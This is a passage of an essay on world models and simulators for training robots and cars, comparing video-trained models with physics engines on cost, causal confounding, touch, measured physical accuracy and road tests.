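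De Witte's strongest case depends on a third term, the cost of each new scene. The Interactive World Simulator needs new recordings and a new network for every task. A general model such as Genie costs far more to train, but its developer can spread that cost over any number of scenes, and a new scene takes only a sentence or a photograph. With a conventional engine, a robot maker who wants ten thousand different stations, each for a few rollouts, would have to pay someone to write each one. At 11 minutes a scene, a system like VDAWorld could write them all in about 76 days of running time, or less than a day on a hundred machines. The general world model therefore has an advantage in variety, but it is shrinking, because the progress in language models that helps steer Genie 4 also makes simulators cheaper to write.

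All these calculations treat a rollout in a video world model as worth the same as one in a physics simulator. Comparing against a slow or needlessly precise competitor can also make almost any learned model look fast. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim documented this problem in 2024 for neural networks trained to predict fluid flow. They reviewed 76 articles claiming that a network beat a standard numerical method and found that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. They recommended comparisons at equal accuracy or equal run time, against a numerical method that is efficient for the problem.

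Comparing a network with a more accurate solver can greatly overstate the network's speed advantage. For a two-dimensional flow, a common type of solver makes errors 16 times larger on a grid four times coarser in each direction. The coarser grid has a 16th as many points and allows time steps four times as long, so the solver does a 64th of the work. If a network with an error of 1% runs 50 times faster than a solver with an error of 0.06%, the same solver on the coarser grid would match the network's accuracy and finish sooner.

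McGreivy and Hakim did not study video models, but a similar doubt applies to VDAWorld's speed advantage, since Wan2.2 is a slow model built for picture quality. A real-time video model would produce a five-second clip in five seconds. If its clips were as accurate as Wan2.2's, VDAWorld, which takes 11 minutes to write a program, would save time only for someone who wanted more than about 130 clips of the same scene.

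## What video can teach about acting, and what it leaves out

A cheap world model is no use for practice if it mispredicts what a robot's choices depend on. De Witte's fifth premise is that video contains the dynamics that matter for acting, and testing that premise requires a way to tell which dynamics matter.

A world model needs to keep a detail only if leaving it out could change which action is best. The delivery robot in the station should steer around a red suitcase and a blue one in the same way, so it can ignore colour, but it needs to know whether the suitcase is rolling. Action-relevant dynamics are the changes in a scene that matter in this sense.

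Christopher Grimm and colleagues made a stricter version of the test precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Reinforcement learning often estimates v(s), the total reward that a policy can expect from state s onwards. The worth of an action is then

r + γ × (average of v(s′)),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this sum always comes out the same in both. Such a model ranks the robot's options correctly even if every suitcase in it is grey.

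Grimm and colleagues also proved that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models qualify, until only an exact copy of the environment is left. For example, a model that ignores colour is not enough when the robot has to find a passenger's lost red suitcase.

This result helps explain a dispute about how much a world model should predict. DeepMind's MuZero matched the best earlier program at Go, chess and shogi without predicting what the board would look like, but its only goal in each game was to win. General Intuition wants one model for many machines and jobs. McCormick and De Witte think predicting whole pictures tends to work better when visual details matter or when the developer doesn't yet know the task. Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs builds models that predict compressed codes instead of pictures, replies that any model that tries to predict every detail of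 an unpredictable world will fail.

An agent's senses and controls also limit what a model has to contain. In *AI in a Vat* (2025), Fernando Rosas, Alexander Boyd and Manuel Baltieri looked for the smallest simulated world that an agent could not distinguish from the full one. In one example, a robot holds a pack of 52 cards and can either move the top card to the back or shuffle the pack. It sees only whether the top card is red or black. A complete model would track the order of the pack, which has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possibilities. But the probability that the next card is red depends only on how many red and black cards have appeared since the last shuffle, and there are at most 729 combinations of those two counts. After ten red cards and six black ones, for instance, the next is red with probability 16/36.

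Those counts are enough only for the first pass through the pack. After that the cards repeat in the same order, so a good model has to store the order of the colours. There are only about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible orders.

A model for a robot that has only a camera needs to predict only images, but it must keep track of anything hidden that will affect later images, such as a wet floor. If the robot also has pressure sensors in its fingers, the model must predict pressure too, which ordinary video does not record.

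### Braking and slow traffic

A video shows only what followed the action somebody took. Suppose a developer trains a world model on 1,000 dashcam clips. In 200 of them, there is a queue of traffic round the next bend, out of the camera's view, and a satnav has usually warned the driver. Drivers brake in 190 of those 200 clips but in only 40 of the other 800. Whether or not the driver brakes, traffic is slow ten seconds later in 90% of the clips with a queue and 5% of those without.

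| What the driver did | Clips | Slow traffic afterwards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 230 | 173 | 75% |
| Did not brake | 770 | 47 | 6% |

A model that receives only the pictures and the position of the brake pedal will learn that braking brings on slow traffic. A policy that practises inside it could learn to avoid traffic jams by staying off the brake. In this example, braking has no effect on the traffic at all. Weighting the two cases by how often queues occur gives

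P(slow | do(brake)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22,

and the answer for not braking is the same. The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for making something happen, as opposed to observing that it happened.

The world model's formula, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), is an ordinary conditional probability, although McCormick and De Witte describe it as a prediction based on intervention. It gives the effect of an intervention only if the state includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, which here would include the satnav's warning. Giving the model the warning would solve the problem, as would footage from cars that braked at random moments, but recording the driver's pedal does not.

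Even a model that knows about the queue needs examples of the unusual choice, and only ten of the 1,000 clips show a driver who doesn't brake for a queue. Robot recordings have the same weakness. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DreamDojo* that most come from expert demonstrations, and that existing video world models often fail to respond to actions the experts didn't take. To test for this, the team recorded a robot doing things such as patting a toy or reaching for an object and missing it.

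### Guessing the action from two frames

Most video comes with no record of the actions. One remedy is an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates an action from the frames before and after it. Estimating the action is easier than predicting the future, because the outcome is already visible. If the view from the robot's camera has swung to the right, the robot probably turned right.

A developer first records a small set of clips along with the actions taken in them, and trains the inverse model on these. The inverse model then labels a much larger collection of ordinary video, and the developer trains a world model or a policy on the labeled video. OpenAI did this for Minecraft in *Video PreTraining* (2022). Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software logged their keypresses and mouse movements. The inverse model trained on these recordings got about 91% of keypresses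 right, and OpenAI used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video.

If errors at that rate were independent, ten labels in a row would all be correct only 39% of the time. But the errors probably cluster where different actions produce the same picture. For example, a player pushing forward against a wall sees almost the same view as one standing still. McCormick and De Witte cite a pilot's rudder, which doesn't show in a cockpit video of a landing. They argue that inferred actions look good on benchmarks but perform very poorly on edge cases, though they have a commercial interest in this argument because their company owns the main alternative.

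Some gameplay videos record the player's actions, because the player displays an image of the controller on screen that lights up with each button press. NitroGen, a game-playing model, was pretrained on 40,000 hours of video with actions extracted from such displays. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NitroGen AI boosts game success by 52% in new testing*, the pretrained model outperformed one that started from scratch with the same data and compute.

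### How DreamDojo learned from people's hands

A person washing up presses no buttons. For footage like this, Nvidia's DreamDojo uses latent actions, codes for what changed between two frames.

The network that produces the codes consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes two consecutive frames and outputs 32 numbers. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and those 32 numbers. Training requires no labels. A frame of 320 by 240 pixels has 230,400 colour values, so the code is far too small to hold a copy of it. The decoder already has the sink and the plates from the first frame, so the encoder does best by using its 32 numbers for movement. A small penalty on codes that stray from a standard bell curve further limits how much they can carry. When the team looked up frames with similar codes, they found people and robots making the same movement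 in quite different surroundings.

DreamDojo began as Cosmos-Predict2.5, an Nvidia video model. The team trained it on 44,711 hours of first-person video, mostly crowdsourced from homes, shops, factories and schools, using latent actions in place of motor commands. For each robot, they then replaced the layer that receives latent actions with one that takes the robot's real commands, and continued training on that robot's recordings. Jim Fan of Nvidia, quoted by The Decoder, describes this as separating "how the world looks and behaves" from "how this particular robot actuates".

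Gao and colleagues tested how much the latent actions contributed. They trained four versions of the model, gave each the same further training on recordings of a humanoid robot, and had them predict videos of the robot handling objects not in those recordings. The scores below measure how closely the predicted pictures match the real ones, pixel by pixel. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra point means about 21% less squared error.

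| Training on human video | Objects from the team's lab | Objects from EgoDex, a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Video without actions | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Video with latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Video with actions from hand-tracking equipment | 20.96 | 20.47 |

On the EgoDex objects, video without actions did not help. Latent actions gave 75% of the improvement that hand-tracking gave on those objects, and 88% on the lab objects. This is good evidence that a network can recover most of the missing action labels when a head-mounted camera films the wearer's hands.

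However, latent actions reduced squared error by only 8 or 9%. Pixel scores may understate the benefit, because much of each picture is background that hardly changes. When 12 volunteers compared videos of unfamiliar scenes, they preferred the larger finished DreamDojo to a model trained without the human video about 73% of the time, both for physical correctness and for following the robot's commands.

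The results also cast doubt on how much the quantity of video matters. The team compared models trained on increasingly large collections of video. On actions absent from the robot recordings, 55 hours of lab footage raised the score by 0.28 points, and the remaining 44,656 hours added only 0.10. The pattern was similar on the other tests. All these models trained for the same number of steps, about a third as many as the final version, so the largest collection may have helped more with longer training.

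How the model received its actions made more difference. One version gave every frame the whole sequence of commands, including those still to come. Another gave each compressed frame only the four commands that applied to it, which reduced squared error on the unusual actions by about 26%. A later command can't affect an earlier frame, so including it only gives the network misleading patterns to learn.

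Latent actions would probably work less well in the station. The code describes whatever changed between frames, and in a cook's kitchen that is mostly the cook's hands. In the station, the same 32 numbers would have to cover the robot's turn and the steps of forty commuters. The encoder also has access to the next frame, so the code can include the outcome. If a cup slips, the code may include the fall, and the world model then learns to draw a fall when the code contains one instead of learning to predict when cups slip.

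### Game clips with recorded actions

General Intuition records actions when they happen, so it doesn't have to infer them. Players upload more than a billion clips a year to its sister company, Medal, according to McCormick and De Witte, and Takahashi reports that the total is on course to reach three billion. McCormick and De Witte write that Medal stores the names of in-game actions, such as "move forward", and never the keys. The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) instead describes the labels as recording exactly which button a player presses and when. The essay's account is probably right, because De Witte co-wrote it. Names are also more useful for training, because players can assign the same button to different actions.

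Game clips also reduce the problem of hidden causes. A driver's decision may depend on a mirror or a satnav that the dashcam doesn't film, whereas a player decides mostly from the screen, which Medal records. Some causes remain hidden, such as a teammate's warning over a headset or something the player saw before the clip began.

Players choose which moments to upload. De Witte sees this as a strength because it produces a collection full of crashes and narrow escapes. Takahashi reports him saying that the collection captures more simulated accidents on any given day than happen across the United States. But the choice also distorts the odds. Suppose a jump between two rooftops succeeds one time in ten, and players upload half of their successes but only one in fifty of their failures. The jump then succeeds in about 74% of the clips, and a world model trained on them would make it look easy.

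The physics in the clips comes from game engines. Human players make the decisions, but programmers' rules determine how a car crumples and whether bystanders run. A world model trained on these clips therefore learns the consequences of actions largely from conventional simulators, including their errors. McCormick and De Witte's answer is to train on many different games. They expect that a model trained this way will need only a little further training to treat the real world as one more game world. This is plausible for finding a way through a building, since many games have walls, momentum and objects hidden behind others. It is much less plausible for predicting how people react to a shout of "fire", because players know that they can't burn.

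### From a game controller to a hand

McCormick and De Witte describe three transfer curves, which together would show how much data of each kind a model needs before it works on a new machine.

Input modality transfer means carrying skill over from one set of controls to another. A typical game controller has two sticks and two triggers, which give six continuous signals, plus buttons. That is enough to steer a cart, or a robot that accepts commands such as "forward" and "turn left". A robot hand with 20 joints needs about 20 signals that depend on one another and on the position of the arm. The essay concedes that expecting controller skill to transfer cleanly to such a hand is a bet "without scaling laws to back it up". General Intuition has given humanoids lower priority for this reason.

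Sensor transfer concerns signals that a camera doesn't provide, such as touch, depth and the robot's own joint positions. The essay cites Tesla, which spent years working out how much laser-scanner data it needed before its cars could do without the scanners. Environment transfer covers harder surroundings, such as the crowded stadium.

Nobody has measured these curves. McCormick and De Witte warn that a company collecting 100,000 hours of robot data may find that 10,000 would have been enough, or that 90,000 came from the wrong situations. The same uncertainty applies to billions of game clips.

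Developers have a strong reason to teach robots from video, because robot data is scarce. Each hour needs a machine, an operator and somebody to reset the scene. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, combined selections from six families of robot datasets, some of them simulated, for a total of just over 10,000 hours, less than a quarter of DreamDojo's human video. Developers usually compromise by training on video first and adding a little robot data at the end, as Meta did for V-JEPA 2 with 62 hours of robot recordings.

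Silicon Canals reports that a General Intuition model trained on games steered a four-legged robot, using only its front camera, after just eight minutes of real-world data. This is an encouraging result for robots with simple controls. Four-legged robots usually have a built-in controller that turns commands such as "forward" into leg movements, and developers often train such controllers in physics simulators. If this robot had one, the video-trained model set the robot's direction while the built-in controller moved its legs.

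### What a camera cannot feel

Suppose the station's robot has to hand somebody a paper cup of coffee that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams) and buckles when gripped with 10 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, a finger and thumb must each press with at least 3 newtons to stop the cup from slipping. A video of somebody lifting the cup looks much the same for any grip between 3 and 10 newtons, so a robot that copies the movement may still crush the cup or drop it.

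In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks raises this objection to plans by Figure and Tesla to train humanoids on video of people at work. Brooks has built robots for decades, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money.

He argues that machine learning's successes in speech, images and language each relied on ways of capturing signals that engineers had already refined for human use. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, so a network trained on the compressed signal still had everything necessary to recognise words. Nobody has comparable technology to record touch, store it and play it back. Video of hands therefore omits touch, which people depend on, and more video won't supply it.

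In an experiment at Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

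She did light the match, though, using her eyes and the forces she could still feel in her muscles. The experiment shows that acting without touch is slow and clumsy, but not that a robot must learn from recordings of touch. A robot could learn from video how a task should look, then learn how hard to squeeze by practising with its own sensors or in a physics simulator. It may not always need touch sensors. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a five-fingered OpenAI robot hand that turned a block in its palm using cameras and fingertip tracking. The hand learned to do this in a physics simulator that calculated the contact forces.

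Other researchers add touch to the training data. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements, and the wearer feels resistance at the joints. The recordings combine skilled human movement with readings from the robot's own touch sensors.

Carolina Higuera and colleagues added touch-sensor readings to a world model in *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026). When a gripper hides an object from the camera, a model that uses only images may predict that the object vanishes or jumps. On real robot tasks, the model with touch achieved success rates up to 35% higher than a version without it. This supports Brooks on the value of touch, but also suggests that a world model can learn about touch from suitable data.

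Touch data is still scarce, and Ye and colleagues list the need for large touch datasets first among six open problems for robot learning. Physics simulators can already label every contact with almost no extra computation, but those labels are only as accurate as the simulator's approximation of friction and force.

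## How closely each kind of simulator matches measured physics

A policy trained in a simulator learns that simulator's friction and gravity along with the task, so errors in the motion can matter as much as the price of each simulated step. Finding those errors requires performing a physical experiment, recording it precisely and comparing the recording with the simulation. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) does this for both physics engines and video-generation models, using the same set of experiments.

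The set has 22 kinds of experiment. Eight use rigid objects, such as a cube sliding down a slope or a bouncing ball. In one, the team wound up a rope. Six use cloth, which the team stretched, flung, let sag or pulled out from under other objects. In the other seven, the team squeezed, twisted or bent soft solids such as foam. Sixteen infrared cameras tracked small reflective markers on the objects 180 times a second, to within a millimetre. The team repeated each experiment 20 times.

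They also measured the properties that a physics engine needs as inputs. For friction, they let a cube slide down a slope. If the slope has angle θ, the cube accelerates at

a = g (sin θ − μ cos θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction, so its measured acceleration gives μ. The numbers fit together well. With the team's value of 0.28 for plastic on wood, the formula predicts 2.53 metres per second squared on a 30-degree slope, and the cube in the benchmark itself accelerated at 2.57.

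### How the physics engines scored

The team rebuilt 14 of the experiments in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. They gave each engine the measured properties and starting positions and left the other settings at their defaults. For most experiments, the score is the simulation's distance from the average real run, divided by a typical real run's distance from that average. A score of 1 means the simulation is about as close to the average as one more real trial would be.

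| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.0 |
| Plastic wedge falling into a groove | 1.5 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| Rubber ball bouncing | 15.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Satin sagging | 7.9 | 11.7 | 19.9 |
| Satin flung through the air | 128 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Soft foam twisted | 17.1 | 10.9 | 16.8 |

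The engines mostly match measured sliding well, but all three match bouncing, cloth and foam poorly. No engine is the most accurate on every test, and the one that is most accurate on the turntable is by far the least accurate on flung satin.

The scores also depend on how repeatable the real event is. Isaac Sim and Newton both scored well for stretching satin, at 0.73, but the test was easy to pass because repeated pulls on the satin differed from one another about ten times as much as repeated pulls on rayon or nylon did. On the other five fabrics, Isaac Sim scored between 5.9 and 18.

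In a Newton's cradle, a ball swings into one end of a hanging row and the ball at the far end swings out. The real cradle transferred 93% of the incoming momentum, compared with about 24% in the Newton physics engine and about 19% in Isaac Sim. Genesis produced no usable run.

The engines may not be the only cause of this. The team's written description of the cradle lists a coefficient of restitution of 0.20, meaning that the balls separate at 20% of their closing speed. A ball that strikes an identical one passes on (1 + e)/2 of its speed, where e is that coefficient. Four collisions in a row would then pass on 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the first ball's speed, and passing on 93% would need a coefficient of about 0.96. If the engines also received 0.20, they were simulating balls much less elastic than the real ones.

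### Why physics engines miss

Wrong input values are the most familiar cause of simulation error. If a programmer guessed a friction coefficient of 0.35 for the plastic cube instead of measuring 0.28, the simulated cube's acceleration would be about a quarter too low. With a coefficient above 0.58, the cube would not slide at all. Mass does not affect the cube's acceleration down the slope, but simulating a robot that pushes a trolley requires the trolley's mass.

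GAUGE removes much of this error by measuring the values, so the remaining errors suggest other causes. On the turntable, for example, the engines started from the same measured friction, yet Newton's score was more than a hundred times Isaac Sim's. The way an engine calculates force from a friction coefficient evidently matters as much as the coefficient.

Simplified contact explains some of the error in the bouncing test. The engines took 180 steps a second, and a ball that has fallen a metre travels about 2.5 centimetres in one step, so an engine can easily register the impact late. On a second score that allows for timing errors, Isaac Sim's result fell from 15.6 to 5.6, while the other two engines stayed at about 15. Isaac Sim's ball apparently followed a more accurate path than the other two, but with the wrong timing.

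For cloth, the engines cannot accept some of the measurements. Woven fabric resists a pull along its threads far more than a pull on the diagonal. The cloth model in Newton assumes the same resistance in every direction, and it can represent only fabrics whose stretching stiffness is two to four times their shear stiffness (the resistance to being pulled askew). For any other fabric, the team replaced the measured shear stiffness with the stretching stiffness divided by 2.7. For a fabric with a stretching stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a shear stiffness of 50, the program would use a shear stiffness of 370, about seven times the measured value. Isaac Sim needed a similar substitution, and the cloth model in Genesis has no setting for shear stiffness.

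These results are for default settings, and an engineer who tuned an engine to one fabric could probably do much better. Tuning would not help with objects that are missing from the simulated scene. GAUGE provides little evidence about that problem, because the team knew everything on the table and rebuilt it in simulation. In the station, a strap may trail from a suitcase or there may be spilled coffee on the floor, and a physics engine cannot calculate a skid on coffee that nobody added to the scene. A video-trained world model starts from the camera picture, so the coffee is at least part of its input.

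### How the video models scored

GAUGE tested six video generators on five of its rigid-object experiments, because current models still struggle with soft objects and with keeping three-dimensional shapes consistent. Only Genie 3 takes actions as input. The other generators were two versions each of Wan and Nvidia's Cosmos3, and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Each generator received the first frame of the experiment and a text that described the expected motion and gave details such as masses and friction. Software then tracked the object through the generated clip and used its known size to convert pixels to metres.

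For a sliding or falling object, the team plotted distance against the square of time. Constant acceleration gives a straight line whose slope is half the acceleration. The plot therefore shows separately whether the acceleration is constant and whether its value is correct. The table shows the model that came closest to each measured value.

| Quantity | Measured | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden cube on a slope, m/s² | 2.58 | 2.06 (Cosmos3-Nano) |
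| Plastic cube on a slope, m/s² | 2.57 | 0.75 (Wan-2.2) |
| Metal cube on a slope, m/s² | 2.67 | 0.43 (Genie 3) |
| Falling ball, m/s² | 9.81 | 1.84 (Seedance 2.0) |
| Period of a pendulum, seconds | 1.06 | 1.83 (Wan-2.7) |
| Share of momentum a cradle passes on | about 1 | 0.76 (Wan-2.2) |

Some models produced the right kind of curve but with values far from the measured ones. Cosmos3-Super gave the straightest line for the falling ball, but its acceleration was 0.088 m/s², less than 1% of gravity. At that rate, a one-metre fall takes nearly five seconds instead of less than half a second. A text listing unphysical behaviour to avoid helped Cosmos3-Super with the falling ball but made its wooden cube's motion far less regular.

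No single change of speed would correct all of Seedance's clips, so its errors are not just uniform slow motion, which a developer could fix by speeding the clips up. A clip that runs k times too slowly makes accelerations appear k² times too small. By that reckoning, Seedance's ball fell 2.3 times too slowly, its pendulum swung 3 times too slowly, and its cubes slid between 3.4 and 6 times too slowly.

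In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) test ratios that do not depend on playback speed. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. They ran eight video models on 40 such experiments, and the best, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. In every free-fall clip, the ball stayed visible and moved continuously enough to pass an automatic check, but these clips averaged only 26.61, and up to 15 of those points came from passing the check. So the shape of the motion is often wrong, regardless of its speed. All eight models scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels, where the correct result is a still, familiar picture.

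The exam's measuring software gave 97.5 to animations that obeyed the laws exactly. Human judgement is a less reliable standard. When two people ranked pairs of generated clips by physical correctness, they agreed on only 57% of the pairs, and the software's ranking matched a person's on 52%.

*GAUGE* does not show directly which kind of simulator is better, because it scores them by different formulas and gives the physics engines exact starting positions that the video models never receive. The fairest comparison is on the pendulum, where Isaac Sim and Newton made the period 9 or 10% too long and the closest video model made it 73% too long. Genesis made the period about two and a half times its real length, which was worse than several video models. The text prompts probably also helped the video models. *GAUGE*'s prompt for the ball describes a free fall and then bounces of diminishing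 height, and *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because of the prompt.

### Why video models miss

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test of video models trained from scratch on clips from a simple two-dimensional physics simulator. The clips showed coloured balls moving at constant speed, colliding or flying in an arc. The largest model, trained on three million clips, had an error of 0.012 in the speed of a steadily moving ball, compared with 0.010 for measurements of the true clips. The error rose to 0.427 for balls whose size or speed lay outside the training range, and neither more clips nor larger models reliably reduced it.

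The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. The team built scenes from eight types of object and tested the models on ten combinations left out of training. Increasing the number of training combinations from six to 60 cut the share of clips that looked physically wrong from 67% to 10%. This result is relevant to the station because most events there are new combinations of ordinary things.

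Kang and colleagues concluded that the models copied the nearest training example instead of applying a rule. A model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse without cause. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball, because it matched examples more by colour than by shape. Recent models also rely too much on appearance. What-If World, a 2026 benchmark, changes one thing in a scene and checks whether the outcome changes as it should. Models scored 40.4% when the change was in colour or size and 14.2% when it was in mass, which is not visible.

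Later work is more encouraging. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six large pretrained video models on 5,206 clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement as an input, and the training penalised only errors in the generated video, with no term for the laws of motion. A real pendulum takes 7.1% longer to swing when it starts from 60 degrees than from 10, because at large angles gravity pulls it back less strongly than a simple spring would. Five of the six models learned this, although the effect made up only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training clips.

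This suggests that the failures in Kang's study do not apply to every law a video model might learn. But the lamp is one narrow system with thousands of dedicated clips, and the test pendulums, at 0.70 to 1.76 metres, were fairly close to the training range of 0.81 to 1.51 metres. Before the extra training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 cases, which agrees with GAUGE. The models also learned sustained swinging better than brief impacts. With a rocking block, they failed to reproduce what happened as it struck the ground.

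The lamp example also shows how errors carry forward in a long rollout. The models generated 12 seconds of video in two-second pieces, and for each piece they inferred the lamp's motion only from the frames of the piece before. If those frames put the lamp slightly too far to the left or made it slightly too slow, the next piece started from that error. The models were not trained to recover from their own errors, because the previous frames were always correct during training. Physics engines also drift, but less in this kind of test. Over 3,000 frames, Isaac Sim's frictionless pendulum lost 3.4% of its energy and Genesis's gained 4.1%.

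A model that can reproduce the effects of gravity may still fail to do so when its input doesn't show motion. When Li and colleagues gave Hunyuan, one of the six models, a single image of the lamp at 60 degrees, it generated a video in which the lamp stayed at that angle. When they gave it two seconds of earlier movement ending in the same position, the lamp swung correctly.

### Learning a scene's hidden properties

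Some errors occur because pictures don't show a relevant fact, such as the weight of a sealed parcel. A world model that predicts from pictures alone can do no better than assume a typical weight.

In *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), the robot first touches objects with a few exploratory movements, which may be random. A small network compresses the recorded images and actions into one token, a short list of numbers, which the world model uses in every prediction. The network is trained without labels for mass or friction. *PhysiCalWorld* only groups the training clips by scene, so that clips sharing the same hidden properties stay together, and the network learns to produce a token that improves predictions for other clips of the same scene.

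The method was tested in four simulated tasks, in which a robot used the model to plan its actions. Each task had 15 settings of the hidden properties that did not occur in training, and the score is the number of successes in 75 attempts at that task. The baseline is the same world model without the token, and the last column gives the results for a version that received the true property values.

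| Task | Hidden properties | Baseline | With the token | With true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | centre of mass | 53% | 63% | 60% |
| Moving a two-joint arm | joint damping | 52% | 61% | 87% |
| Bouncing a ball into a cup | energy lost in the bounce | 44% | 80% | 87% |
| Sliding a puck to a target | mass, friction and air drag | 27% | 56% | 67% |

The gains in the last two tasks are large, but those in the first two are only seven extra successes each, which could be partly luck. The method also held up better than the version with true values when the arm's damping went beyond the training range. It needs exploratory movements that touch something, and it assumes that the properties stay fixed afterward, so a robot's estimate of a suitcase's drag would be out of date once the owner unpacked it. All four tasks ran in simulators, so the results do not establish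 how well the method works with real friction.

An engineer can also fit a physics engine by adjusting its mass and friction settings until it reproduces a few recorded pushes. This works only for properties the engine has a setting for, as the fabric results showed.

### Realism, accuracy and usefulness

Most research on world models has focused on goals other than physical correctness. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 200 papers published between 2018 and June 2026. Physical correctness was a main contribution in 34 of them (17%), and control over what the model generates was a main contribution in 125. These figures count what researchers worked on and don't measure how good the models are. Only six of the 163 papers that presented a model described one that lets a user look up an object's state or physical properties during a run.

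A model can do well on visual realism and badly on physical accuracy. The review cites a study of GameNGen, a network that generates the game Doom, in which viewers did only a little better than chance at telling its pictures from those of the real game. This kind of study does not measure whether objects move at the right speed. In the earthquake experiment, Cosmos and Hunyuan drew the lamp more faithfully than Wan, but Wan placed it more accurately, with an average error of 18.7 millimetres against 22.3 for Hunyuan and 24.9 for Cosmos.

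More accurate predictions also do not always lead to better control. In the puck task, Luo and colleagues compared their token with a version that first estimated the mass, friction and drag as numbers, which requires labelled training data. The predicted and true positions of the puck overlapped by 73.8% with the token and 69.6% with the estimated numbers. But planning succeeded 56% of the time with the token and 69% with the estimated numbers. This may be because overlap is averaged over a whole rollout, whereas the task depends mostly on where the puck stops.

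A coffee cup knocked off a counter falls 30 centimetres in a quarter of a second. With Seedance's gravity, the fall would take more than half a second, so a robot that practised catching cups at that speed would close its hand too late. A robot that only had to steer around the spilled coffee could learn to do so with either gravity.

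## Robots and cars trained inside learned and physics simulators

A robot that practised catching cups in a simulator where objects fall too slowly would fail to catch real ones. Most simulator errors are subtler, and only trials on real machines, not measurements of the errors, show how much they harm a policy. For policies trained inside a world model, these trials also test De Witte's sixth premise, that learning from video carries over to real machines.

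If the maker of the delivery robot wanted to choose between a learned simulator and a physics simulator, the fair test would be to train a copy of the same policy in each and run both on the same robot in the same station. Both copies would need the same real recordings, GPU time and staff time for building scenes. Otherwise the result could mislead, because a learned simulator needs real recordings before policy training begins, while a physics simulator needs engineers' time. A policy with a better vision network might also do better whichever simulator it trained in. The maker would need many trials too, since seven successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

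None of the studies below holds all of these equal.

### Learning to steer in generated video

Comma.ai trained driving policies in both a learned and a conventional simulator and tested them on public roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in policies that only copy recorded drivers. People mostly keep to the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show the road from half a metre to one side. A policy that steers slightly wrong soon sees a view it never saw in training, and then steers worse. In a simulator, it can drift off-centre and learn to recover.

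Goff and colleagues built two simulators for this. The first, which they call reprojective, uses 3D geometry to redraw each frame of real dashcam footage as the camera would see it from a slightly different position. Everything else in the scene moves as it did in the recording. The company's blog post, also titled *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), gives the example of a neighbouring driver who never reacts when the simulated car swerves.

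The other simulator is a world model. The 2026 release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe a later version of it, which has 2 billion weights and learned from 2.5 million minutes of video from customers' cars. For each practice run, the model receives two seconds of a recorded drive and one second from later in the same drive, which shows where the human driver ended up. The policy, which sees only the present and the past, chooses an action, and the world model generates the next frame. The world model also predicts the action that would bring the car to the known ending, and training pushes the policy towards that action.

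The world model both simulates the road and supplies the actions the policy learns to imitate, so comma doesn't need to write a reward. The method also keeps the policy close to what people did in the recordings, which suits lane keeping better than finding a new way to recover from a skid.

The policy trained in the world model outperformed plain imitation learning in tests where the policy's own steering determined what it saw next. McCormick and De Witte also write that it outperformed policies trained in conventional simulators, but the evidence for this is weak. The comparison was with a policy trained in the reprojective simulator, which is made from real driving footage, and not with one trained in a hand-built world such as CARLA or Gigaflow. Both policies passed all 24 tests of one kind, and on another set of 20, one passed all of them and the other passed 19.

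The two policies also had similar results on the road. Five hundred users drove with them over two months. They let the policy trained in the world model drive for 52.49% of the distance and the policy trained in the reprojective simulator for 48.10%. This is a real advantage for the world model if it holds up, but the figure measures how willing people were to leave the software on, which also depends on their roads and habits.

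The later release is better evidence for the world model. The reprojective simulator could handle only small changes in speed, so comma had trouble showing its policies how to accelerate or slow down to a sensible speed, and they did not reliably choose one on the highway. According to the release notes, the new policy, the first for which the world model supplied both the video and the plans, does this much more confidently. Drivers testing it now prefer letting the network control speed over using openpilot's older cruise control. The learned simulator was useful here because it could produce situations that the reprojective one couldn't, and the compute needed per step had little to do with it.

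### Robot arms that practised in generated video

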